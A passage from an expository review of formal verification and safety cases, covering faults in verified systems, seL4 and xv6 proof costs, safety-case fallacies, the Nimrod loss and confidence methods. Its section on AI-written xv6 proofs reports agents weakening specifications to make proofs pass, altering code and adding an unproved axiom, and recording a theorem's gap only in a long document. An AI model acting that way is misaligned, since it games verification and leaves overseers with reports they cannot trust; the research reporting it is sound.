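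To demonstrate the fault in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer detected repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the correctness condition, a standard one in the field, to include this protection. The two groups of experts had therefore understood the same term to guarantee different things, and the formal specification had not revealed the difference.

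The script's fault was potentially the worst, because it could make the tools approve any program at all, including one that asserted something false.

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are larger and have many more users. But they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months of looking, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. They explain that a proved component can fail in a way its proof was meant to exclude only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools have a gap in the same place. The kit they built from their findings to test the unproved parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

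### A verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can undo the benefit of a proof about the original program. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random programs, each with only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every one of these compilers sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

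One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found two groups of wrong-code faults in it:

- Six were in the unproved first stage, which reads the source code. In one case, the translated program decided that −1 was not less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1.
- Two came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist. The next tool in the chain rejected it.

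The second group corresponds to a false domain property in KAOS. The proof was valid for the processor the developers had described, but real PowerPC processors are different.

Yang and colleagues found no faults in CompCert's proved middle stages, although all the other compilers they tested had faults in theirs. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the first stage, partly because of their reports. Yang and colleagues then used about six years of processor time to test the newer version and found no case where it produced wrong code.

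### The driverless metro in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in 1998 with no drivers. Its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method, a form of classical refinement, and generated the final program from the most concrete model.

The proof took fairly little work. According to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a system safety mailing list, the program had 86,000 lines and the engineers had to prove 27,800 separate statements. Software proved all but 8.1% of these automatically, and people proved the remaining 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 per person per working day. The proofs covered only the functions that matter for safety.

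Testing after the proof revealed no bugs in the software. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes an account from some years later that nobody had noted a malfunction since the line opened. This is an impressive record, but it would not show a fault that no situation had yet triggered. The line also used specially coded processors as a safeguard, so the record is not due to the proof alone.

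Software of this kind also relies on data about the track, and the proof assumes that the data have certain properties. For a metro in San Juan, Siemens had to check about 300 such properties. The usual proof tool ran out of memory on about 80 of them, so engineers spent about a person-month checking those by hand and found several faults. Another tool, ProB, later found the same faults in a few minutes. The proof of the program could not have revealed these faults because they were in its assumptions. ProB can check whether the data have the required properties, but somebody still has to compare the data with the actual track.

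### Why a proof cannot check its own premises

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a way of describing requirements that helps explain this pattern. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, which is the part of the world outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Domain knowledge connects the two. Zave stresses that all three are about the environment. (KAOS uses different names. Jackson's requirement is roughly a KAOS goal, and his specification is roughly what KAOS calls the requirements on the software.)

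For the program that alerts the air traffic controller, a complete justification has four steps.

| Step | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The program meets its specification. | Whenever the radar reading is 10,000 m or less, the program shows an alert in the next state. | Proof |
| The specification and the domain knowledge imply the requirement. | If the radar, the controller and both crews perform as assumed, the aircraft stay at least 1,000 m apart. | Proof |
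| The domain knowledge is true. | The radar reading is never more than five seconds late. | Measurement |
| The requirement is the right one. | A distance of 1,000 m is enough. | Judgement and experience |

The proofs of CompCert and the metro software belong to the first step, and KAOS's satisfaction argument belongs to the second. No proof can complete the third step, because a proof only derives conclusions from premises. An engineer could try to use facts about the radar's electronics to prove that it is never late, but would then need evidence for those facts.

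The fourth step has the same difficulty. A program that matches a mistaken specification passes verification, as the altered version of IronFleet did. Formal tools can still help people notice the mistake. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could take the counter to any value. Only someone who already expects one request to count once would recognize this result as a problem.

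### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of code in the language C, 7,500 of them verified, and 200,000 lines of proof. For comparison, the machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem, a famous result about colouring maps, has about 60,000 lines. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort.

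| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifying seL4 and proving that the code meets the specification | 11.5 |
| Proving security properties | 4.1 |

The first three rows come to 22.7 person-years, or $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would cost $127 per line, because the tools already existed. The industry's rule of thumb for a less demanding level of certification was about $1,000 per line. Proof was cheap compared with other ways of reaching very high assurance, but the correctness proof still took about nine times as much work as developing the kernel.

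Changes also took a lot of work. One set of large new features took several months to design and write, and then 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

In return, verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, some of which could crash the kernel or open a security hole. Student projects and work on another version had uncovered 16 others before the main verification work began.

The formal models used in the security proofs do not include time, so the proofs do not rule out a program learning secrets from how long an operation takes. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that some timing channels of this kind exist in seL4.

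For years, the main objection to proving software correct was the cost. As recently as 2023, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues) reported considerable disagreement about whether machine-checked proofs were practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

### What AI has changed

Language models of the GPT-4o generation were too weak to change this. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cites a test in which such models completed only 38% of the proofs for a verified file system. But by autumn 2026, AI agents had written the proof for an entire operating system kernel.

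Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe using the agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching. Their model of the computer includes several processors running at once, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures. Their main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. This is a safety property in the logician's sense, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it.

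| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, written by people | About 1.3 million lines, written by AI agents |
| Human effort on the proof | 20.5 person-years, including tools | Two researchers over 102 days |
| Reported cost | $362 per line, including the kernel | Under $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers and the researchers' time |

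The comparison is rough because the seL4 proofs cover limits on what one program can learn about another, which the xv6 proof does not, and the xv6 proof covers hardware that the seL4 proofs leave out. Even so, two people working every day for 102 days would put in 204 person-days, less than one person-year. The agents' proof is about 20 times as long as the proof of the four colour theorem.

The bill for the AI may be misleadingly low. Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid a flat subscription for agents that processed about 174 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and might have paid far more if charged by the token. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) uses another AI prover's average price per problem to estimate that redoing seL4's proofs would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million.

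Updating a proof after later changes also takes less time than it used to. The researchers moved the proof to a new version of xv6 on 26 occasions. In the 25 cases they could measure, the agents took a median of 35 minutes. The slowest update took 12.2 hours and involved changing a specification as well as the code.

AI has therefore removed much of the old objection that people must spend years writing proofs and repairing them after each change, though not for every project. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks based on real software with many modules, each requiring both a program and its proof, and found that the agents still fell short. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an account of one person directing many agents to design and verify a chip, adds that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to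 trust.

Some of the work of establishing trust in verification tools is also getting easier. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified checkers for automatic solvers' answers. A solver has to supply a certificate with each answer, and the checker accepts the answer only if the certificate is correct. A crashed solver would supply no certificate, so this method should prevent failures like the one in IronFleet's tools.

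### Does AI help with the specification?

Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make it easier to prove, or weakened it until it guaranteed almost nothing. One agent failed to notice a bug and completed the proof by altering the code and adding an unproved axiom.

A more serious problem emerged near the end. The theorem that files survive a crash assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not cover the case that mattered, a restart after the disk's contents had changed. The proof checker had accepted the theorem. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

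Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced the amount of specification that people have to trust. The kernel's functions have about 85,000 lines of specifications, but the final theorem does not mention them. If two of these specifications conflict, the final proof fails. To know what the theorem means, a reader has to understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and the model of the processor.

That model is the project's main set of domain properties, and it contained two kinds of mistake. The official processor description allowed one processor to restore a memory setting that another had just deleted. This made the model behave worse than the intended hardware and blocked a proof, and the researchers found the mistake when they investigated. Their own disk model was too favourable because it carried out requests in order, while the disk in a widely used emulator sometimes reordered them. This mistake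 made the proof easier, so the proof could not expose it.

The researchers found the disk problem by comparing the model with the results of 77 tests, which they ran on the emulator and, where possible, on two other processor implementations. The tests revealed 35 discrepancies, most of them minor. Agents wrote the test programs, so AI helped check the domain properties, though through testing rather than proof.

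AI can also find specifications that no program could meet. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors in the specifications the researchers had collected. This automates the check for KAOS's consistency condition.

But a specification can be satisfiable and still wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that agents wrote and proved. One component put parts in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys, yet passed every proof. Another worked for only one of its intended settings. Proof could not catch such defects, but weaker checks could, such as known test results, trials with other people's software and human review of the specifications.

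Agents were also poor at choosing the concepts for a specification. They described xv6's file system in terms of raw disk blocks and got stuck until the researchers made them introduce files and directories. The researchers typed about 160,000 words of instructions in all. They found one good use for agents in writing specifications, which was having them attempt proofs from rough drafts. The attempts usually failed, but they showed where the specification needed more thought.

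### How much of this applies to KAOS?

There is little evidence on KAOS-style refinement in industry. The engineers of seL4 and the Paris metro refined software specifications, whereas KAOS starts from goals about the world. The London ambulance study started from such goals, but KAOS's developers carried it out, on a system that had already failed. No one seems to have published a count of the faults in systems developed with KAOS, or of the hours engineers spent on its proofs.

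The fault studies support KAOS indirectly, since many of the faults involved assumptions, which engineers using KAOS examine for obstacles. For instance, negating Chapar's assumption of a reliable network would have led an engineer to lost and repeated messages. The same method would not have revealed the gap in IronFleet's specification unless someone had first written down the goal that each request counts once. Nobody appears to have tested how many of the 16 bugs the method would find.

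Making proofs easier would probably help KAOS less than it helps software verification. KAOS's catalogue of patterns already saves engineers much of the proof work, and the proof about two aircraft takes less than a page. Finding out whether crews really begin to turn within six seconds takes more effort.

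## What safety arguments have missed

A proof checker rejects invalid steps in a formal proof, but only a reader can catch a weak step in a safety argument. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for such steps in real safety cases. They had begun to suspect faulty reasoning while studying accidents, including an airliner crash that a failed low-altitude warning system contributed to.

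### Fallacies in three real safety cases

Greenwell and colleagues chose three published safety cases, one for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, one for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and one for managing Europe's airspace as a single system. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked the steps that looked faulty, and then agreed on which of those steps contained real fallacies.

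| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

They later drew up a list of 33 fallacies that safety engineers should watch for. Three examples show the range:

- Irrelevant reasons: the separation case claimed that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements concerned validity. The others established only that somebody had specified parts of the training.
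- Fallacious composition: the airspace case argued that each region was safe, and concluded that the whole was. It ignored what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.
- Arguing from ignorance: an author writes that no evidence exists of any further hazards, without showing that anybody looked for them.

The second example is the mistake of checking aircraft only in pairs, this time in an argument.

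The reviewers eventually accepted 45 fallacies, but only eight had been found by both. One reason is that the separation case repeated the same faulty inference 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. Even if we count that inference once, only five of 31 were found by both. An organisation that relies on one careful reader should therefore expect to miss many fallacies.

The study is small, and two of the three cases were preliminary. Neither reviewer was an expert on airspace or nuclear waste, and they judged only the reasoning, not the safety of the systems.

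### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The aircraft did have a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had produced between 2001 and 2005.

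The safety case did list the fire hazard, as H73, but BAE Systems left it "open" and "unclassified", meaning that nobody had finished assessing it. BAE Systems left 40% of all hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team then classed H73 as "tolerable" on grounds that Haddon-Cave found plainly inadequate. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* records that BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures.

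Here somebody had listed the hazard but nobody followed it up, whereas in the insulin pump example the engineers had left allergic reactions off the list. In GSN, H73 would have been an undeveloped goal that people treated as finished.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. Evidence against the belief included a history of fuel leaks and a ruptured hot-air duct in another Nimrod in 2004.

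Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes similar faults in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, and described each aircraft as its designers had intended it, ignoring its age. Auditors checked the process rather than the substance. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base took no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. He also warns that GSN diagrams can become so complicated that they give false comfort, and recalls some yards long.

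Some of these complaints predated the accident. An inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write short ones themselves, give operators and maintainers a major role, and rename them "risk cases". Their writers would then argue that the risks are under control, not that the aircraft is safe. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, the official manual on safety cases for British military aircraft, now has a chapter on such pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

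### Does arguing for safety mislead people?

Nancy Leveson (2011) warns in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the engineers' task is to argue that the system is safe.

The bias may also spread to the regulator. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes a colleague's summary of Leveson's view that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to act as adversaries. Ladkin asks why, if the bias is so serious, it does not plague civil aviation, where engineers outside the regulator's staff approve some designs on its behalf. That comparison assumes those engineers are free of the bias, which would itself need evidence. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), from the same list, objects to the psychological term and restates the claim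 as a testable one, that people would wrongly conclude that a system is acceptably safe more often under a safety-case regime than under one where engineers apply specific protective measures and tick them off.

One reply is that somebody independent should challenge the argument. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, agrees that confirmation bias matters and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes emphasize rigorous challenge by the regulator so heavily. He worked on both regimes, so he knows them well but is not neutral. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, but the adviser made no difference. Challenge helps only if the challengers read the case, understand the system and can refuse approval.

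Another reply is to make the search for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, part of the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes how authors can develop each doubt into a small case that confirms or refutes it. They keep the result so that later assessors can see which objections have already been considered.

### Building the argument out of doubts

Eliminative argumentation goes further and makes doubts the main structure of the case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, base it on Francis Bacon's idea that people should believe a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated reasons to doubt it. A successful test therefore counts only if the author of the case can name a doubt that it removes.

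The authors' example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and logs of people using the device show no errors. The authors then list what could be wrong with this evidence.

| Doubt | Eliminated? |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old version of the design. | Yes |
| The review process was deficient. | Yes |
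| The logs are inaccurate. | Yes |
| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. | Yes |
| The users in the trials were not typical. | No |
| The conditions of use were not typical. | No |

The resulting confidence is written as 4|6, read "four out of six", and is not a fraction or a probability. An ordinary safety case might have ended with the clean logs, but with this one the developers know to try the keypad with typical users in typical conditions.

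The score is easy to distort. If an author splits one eliminated doubt into ten smaller ones, 4|6 becomes 13|15, although nobody has learned anything. An author who thinks of only one doubt and eliminates it scores a perfect 1|1. Goodenough and colleagues say the total matters less than the doubts that remain, and focusing on those doubts is the better way to use the method. But a biased author can still fail to think of a doubt, so the method works best when somebody else helps list them.

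### Putting numbers on confidence

Regulators have to make a yes-or-no decision, and they cannot tell from a list of remaining doubts how much doubt is too much. Many standards deal with this through assurance levels. The more harm a failure could do, the higher the level and the more demanding the methods developers have to use. The level indicates how much care is required of developers, not how confident anyone should be in the finished product.

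Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence from the argument itself. Two families of methods are common.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. The analyst supplies probabilities for the evidence and a rule for each step, and a program calculates the probability of the top claim.

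Dempster–Shafer methods separate doubt from ignorance. An analyst who knows nothing about a radar might assign 0 to belief that it works, 0 to disbelief and 1 to uncertainty. After some good but limited tests, the figures might be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rules then combine the figures for separate pieces of evidence into figures for the claims they support.

### Two lines of evidence with one assumption

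Suppose engineers claim that aircraft in Sector A never approach each other faster than 250 m/s. Radar recordings of past traffic contain no faster approach, and a simulation of future traffic produces none. But the simulation uses aircraft speeds measured by the same radar. If the radar underestimates speed, both results will appear to support the claim even if it is false.

The following figures are invented:

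- Before seeing the evidence, the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the claim is false.
- There is a 9% chance that the radar reads low enough to hide fast approaches.
- If the radar is accurate, each line of evidence has a 1% chance of missing a false claim.
- If the claim is true, both lines of evidence support it.

The recordings therefore miss a false claim with probability 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.01 ≈ 0.099. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is false, given good recordings, is (0.1 × 0.099) ÷ (0.1 × 0.099 + 0.9), or about 1.1%.

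The probability that the recordings and the simulation both miss a false claim is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.01² ≈ 0.090, only slightly below the 0.099 for the recordings alone. An analyst who treated the simulation as independent would wrongly calculate it as 0.099 × 0.099.

| Evidence | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Recordings | 1.1% |
| Recordings and simulation, wrongly treated as independent | 0.11% |
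| Recordings and simulation, allowing for the shared radar | 0.99% |
| Recordings, after a separate check cuts the chance of a low reading to 0.1% | 0.12% |

The simulation adds almost nothing, and the engineers would do far better to check the radar. A Bayesian network can represent this if the analyst draws a node for the radar with arrows to both results. But the analyst has to know where the simulation's speeds came from to include that node, because it cannot be derived from a formula.

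### Testing the confidence methods

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or close relatives, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce its developers' example, then changed it to see whether the answer remained sensible.

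They found implausible results for nine of the 12. They could not test the other three because two had no example they could replicate and the third's example was unsuitable.

| Type of method | Change to the example | Calculated support for the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer | The evidence about one of 21 hazards goes from good to very bad. | Falls from 0.80 to 0.77 |
| Dempster–Shafer (the same method) | With that bad evidence in place, the analyst merges 19 well-controlled hazards into one. | Falls from 0.77 to 0.08 |
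| Bayesian network | Confidence that the hazard list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. | Falls from 90% to 86% |

In the first row, which could describe the Nimrod, good evidence about 20 hazards hides bad evidence about the one that may destroy the aircraft, and the method still rates the argument as acceptable. Six of the 12 methods could hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. In the second row, only the labels change, yet the verdict switches from acceptable to unacceptable.

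Another method scores a hazard log with a questionnaire, which asks whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. The log could still get the highest score, because the information exists.

The methods may also be impractical for large arguments. One method needs nine probabilities for every step, and a full safety case might have thousands of steps. Few of the papers say where trustworthy figures would come from, or what score a system should need for approval.

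Graydon and Holloway conclude that regulators should not rely on the 12 methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They don't dispute the underlying mathematics, and they accept that a method with some absurd results might still be right more often than the alternatives, but nobody had shown this for any of the 12.

### How well do people judge arguments?

The evidence for the obvious alternative, expert judgement, is also thin. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski, who developed one of the 12 methods. They asked 31 master's students to judge steps in arguments on a five-point scale, and later to judge some of the same steps again. A student's two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. The method's results differed from the students' answers by about the same amount.

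This suggests that the method reproduces a student's answers about as well as the student does, but it does not show that either is right. Cyra and Górski also appear to have tuned the method on the same answers they used to test it.

In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. The experts had seen a presentation of the method, so the survey measured their impressions of it, not whether it makes assessments more accurate.

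A better test would be to plant known flaws in safety cases and count how many the reviewers find. Greenwell and colleagues planned such trials, with students and professional engineers, to see whether their list of fallacies helped.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

A safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite 400 other documents, so people want to automate the work. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) began looking for ways to detect fallacies by computer because manual review needs expensive experts.

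Chen, Deng and Du (2023), in *Trusta*, built a tool that uses language models to help write safety cases. A model splits each goal into subgoals and translates the goals into formulas. Automatic solvers then check whether the subgoals imply the goal, and a person can correct the result at each stage. They report that the tool found subtle problems that people usually miss.

Researchers compared assurance cases written by ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2 with cases written by people and found them 50% to 80% similar. These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Similarity also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong, because a model would score higher for copying the human author's oversights than for adding a hazard the author had missed. Asking models to find planted flaws would be a better test for them too, provided the researchers also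 counted false alarms.

Even an accurate model might remove part of the benefit of writing a safety case. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their own system better, which might not happen if software did the writing. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about consultants, because the people who knew the Nimrod best had no part in the argument. A model that criticises an engineer's draft avoids this problem more easily than one that writes the draft.

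### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody knows whether safety cases reduce accidents more than other forms of regulation would. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, found almost no serious research on whether the money and effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere. Reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes, and the main review of the subject, from 2017, relied on published accounts and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience.

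Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson replies that she cites no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case regime began, so they cannot show what changed when it was introduced.

Major accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases help. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a major accident would rise only from 37% to 61%, so such a decade would be weak evidence that safety cases had helped. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that they are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

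Comparisons between industries are also difficult because some industries are more uniform than others. Leveson's paper uses American nuclear submarines as a contrast. Wilkinson objects that one organisation runs that fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel, so detailed rules can cover it. Offshore platforms belong to many companies, and even similar ones usually differ in design and equipment. Leveson and Wilkinson could each be right about the industry they have in mind.

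There is some evidence of benefits short of preventing accidents. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review of Britain's safety-case regulations by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were mixed on whether safety culture improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

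Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack good evidence that they work. A controlled experiment would require a company to assure the same system twice, which few managers would pay for. The researchers propose observing how engineers use safety cases and then testing rival explanations of how using them might help or do harm.

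## Combining proofs and arguments in one safety case

Proofs tend to fail because of errors in their assumptions, specifications or tools, while safety cases tend to fail in the reasoning that connects evidence to claims. Many engineers therefore want to use formal proof for the reasoning, and argument to justify the assumptions, specifications and tools that the proof depends on.

Gleirscher and Kugele separate two claims that safety engineers have to support. The first is that the specification rules out all the relevant hazards, and the second is that the design refines the specification. Engineers can often prove the second claim, but they need an argument to show which hazards are relevant.

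Engineers can combine the methods in three main ways. They can cite a proof as one piece of evidence in an ordinary safety case. They can make the top of the case a proof and argue informally for its premises. Or they can write the argument itself in logic and have a computer check it.

### Proof as evidence

The simplest way to combine proofs and arguments is to cite a proof as evidence where a test report would otherwise go. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of heating software with a control function and a monitoring function. The safety case cites simulation for the control function, tests for the monitoring function, and a formal proof that the two functions are independent.

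A reference to a proof alone leaves many questions about the system unanswered. Bourdil, Jenn and Dal Zilio warn in *Building Confidence on Formal Verification Models* that a model may cover only some of a system's properties, or fail to preserve them. In *PLACIDUS*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024) use a template that turns such doubts into separate claims. To support a claim about a system by model checking, an author must support four subgoals. The examples below apply these subgoals to the program that alerts the air traffic controller.

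| Subgoal | Example | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the system. | The model receives radar readings as the real program does. | Tests that compare the two |
| The formula states the intended property. | r ≤ 10,000 ⇒ ○Alert expresses the safety requirement. | Expert review |
| The model checker found no violation. | The run finished and reported success. | The tool's output |
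| The tool is sound. | It reports success only when the property holds. | A second tool, or a verified checker |

The model checker's output establishes only that it found no violation. Nearly all the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems would fall under the other three subgoals. Murphy and colleagues leave the claim about the model undeveloped in their example, which is fair because that claim is usually the hardest to support.

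*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the template with only three subgoals. It drops the claim about the model because the top goal is now about the model instead of the system. A reader who misses this change could easily mistake a result about the model for one about the system.

Software can add some of the formal evidence to a safety case. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), a tool called AdvoCATE runs a code analyser, which checks a program against formal properties and produces certificates that a computer can verify. AdvoCATE then adds the certificates to the case. Early attempts to turn whole proofs into safety arguments worked less well, because the proofs were far too detailed for readers.

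Civil aviation gives formal credit for proof. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives according to how much harm a failure could do. Rushby (2017) counts 71 at the most demanding level, 33 of which require independence, and 26 at Level D. DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers use formal analysis to meet some of the verification objectives that they would otherwise meet by reviews and tests. In return, they have to:

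- use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning;
- justify the claim that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false;
- describe and justify every assumption in the analysis.

These conditions address mostly the same issues as the template. Developers who replace tests with proof also lose the usual measure of how much of the program the tests exercised. They must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. They must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about a program does not establish how the hardware behaves.

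### A formal outer argument

Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, begin at the top of the case with a proof that a system meets its requirement if its parts behave as described. They call this proof the outer argument. They then support its premises with inner arguments, which use an extended version of Toulmin's scheme.

Their simplest example is a program that must show personnel records only to staff in the human resources (HR) department. They start by describing what the program does: when a user asks for a record, it displays the record. Nobody can prove the requirement from this, because nothing in the description distinguishes HR staff from anyone else. The designers could post a guard at the door, check users' credentials, or simply assume that only HR staff use the program. Haley and colleagues consider the assumption dubious and choose credentials.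 In simplified form, the proof then has three premises:

- Displayed → Approved: the program displays a record only if the credential system approves the request.
- Approved → ValidCredentials: the credential system approves only valid credentials.
- ValidCredentials → HRStaff: anyone with valid credentials works in HR.

It follows that Displayed → HRStaff. (Their version also has a premise that every request triggers a check. The proof never uses it, so KAOS's minimality condition would have excluded it.)

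Haley and colleagues support the premises about software by assuming that developers implement the system correctly. The premise about HR staff needs a longer inner argument. Its grounds are that only HR staff receive valid credentials, because honest and reliable administrators hand them over in person. They then look for rebuttals, such as a dishonest employee or an attacker who tricks somebody into helping. To address dishonesty, they have the program log every use of HR credentials and email the HR director about any use from outside the department.

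These additions make misuse easier to detect, but they do not make the premise true. Someone with a borrowed password would still see the record. Haley and colleagues accept that detecting attacks does not completely satisfy a requirement to prevent them. They treat detection as a secondary goal that stands in for the original one.

They also tried the method on a project run by NATS, which manages much of Britain's airspace. NATS was considering whether air traffic controllers could use ADS-B as a main source of aircraft positions. With ADS-B, each aircraft works out its own position from satellite signals and broadcasts it. NATS required reported positions to be accurate to within 300 m and updated every four to six seconds.

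The outer argument was a chain of four implications, from the aircraft receiving satellite signals to the control system having its position. The proof omits both the 300 m and the time limit because the team chose a logic without time, which the project's staff found easier. The proof is therefore much weaker than a KAOS proof would be, and its main use was to list what the system depended on.

The inner arguments produced 12 rebuttals. Nine involved sabotaged equipment, two involved jamming or similar interference, and one involved an aircraft that deliberately broadcast a false position. The team considered the false position an unacceptable terrorist risk and addressed it by comparing when several ground receivers picked up each broadcast to calculate where it came from.

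This led to further rebuttals. The transmitter might be in a small aircraft flying beside a large one, or in cars on the ground. Several carefully timed transmitters could imitate a nonexistent aircraft, and an attacker could disturb a receiver's clock. Conventional radar would deal with all of these, so the analysis led back to radar, whose future role was in question.

Some people on the project saw no point in the outer argument and wanted to go straight to the inner ones, which they enjoyed. Haley and colleagues reply that the outer argument supplies the assumptions that the inner ones test. They also found outsiders useful, since experts tended not to question things that had always worked. The team's diagrams attached each remedy to a single rebuttal, so people considered different kinds of jamming separately when they should have analysed them together.

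### Confining doubt to the evidence

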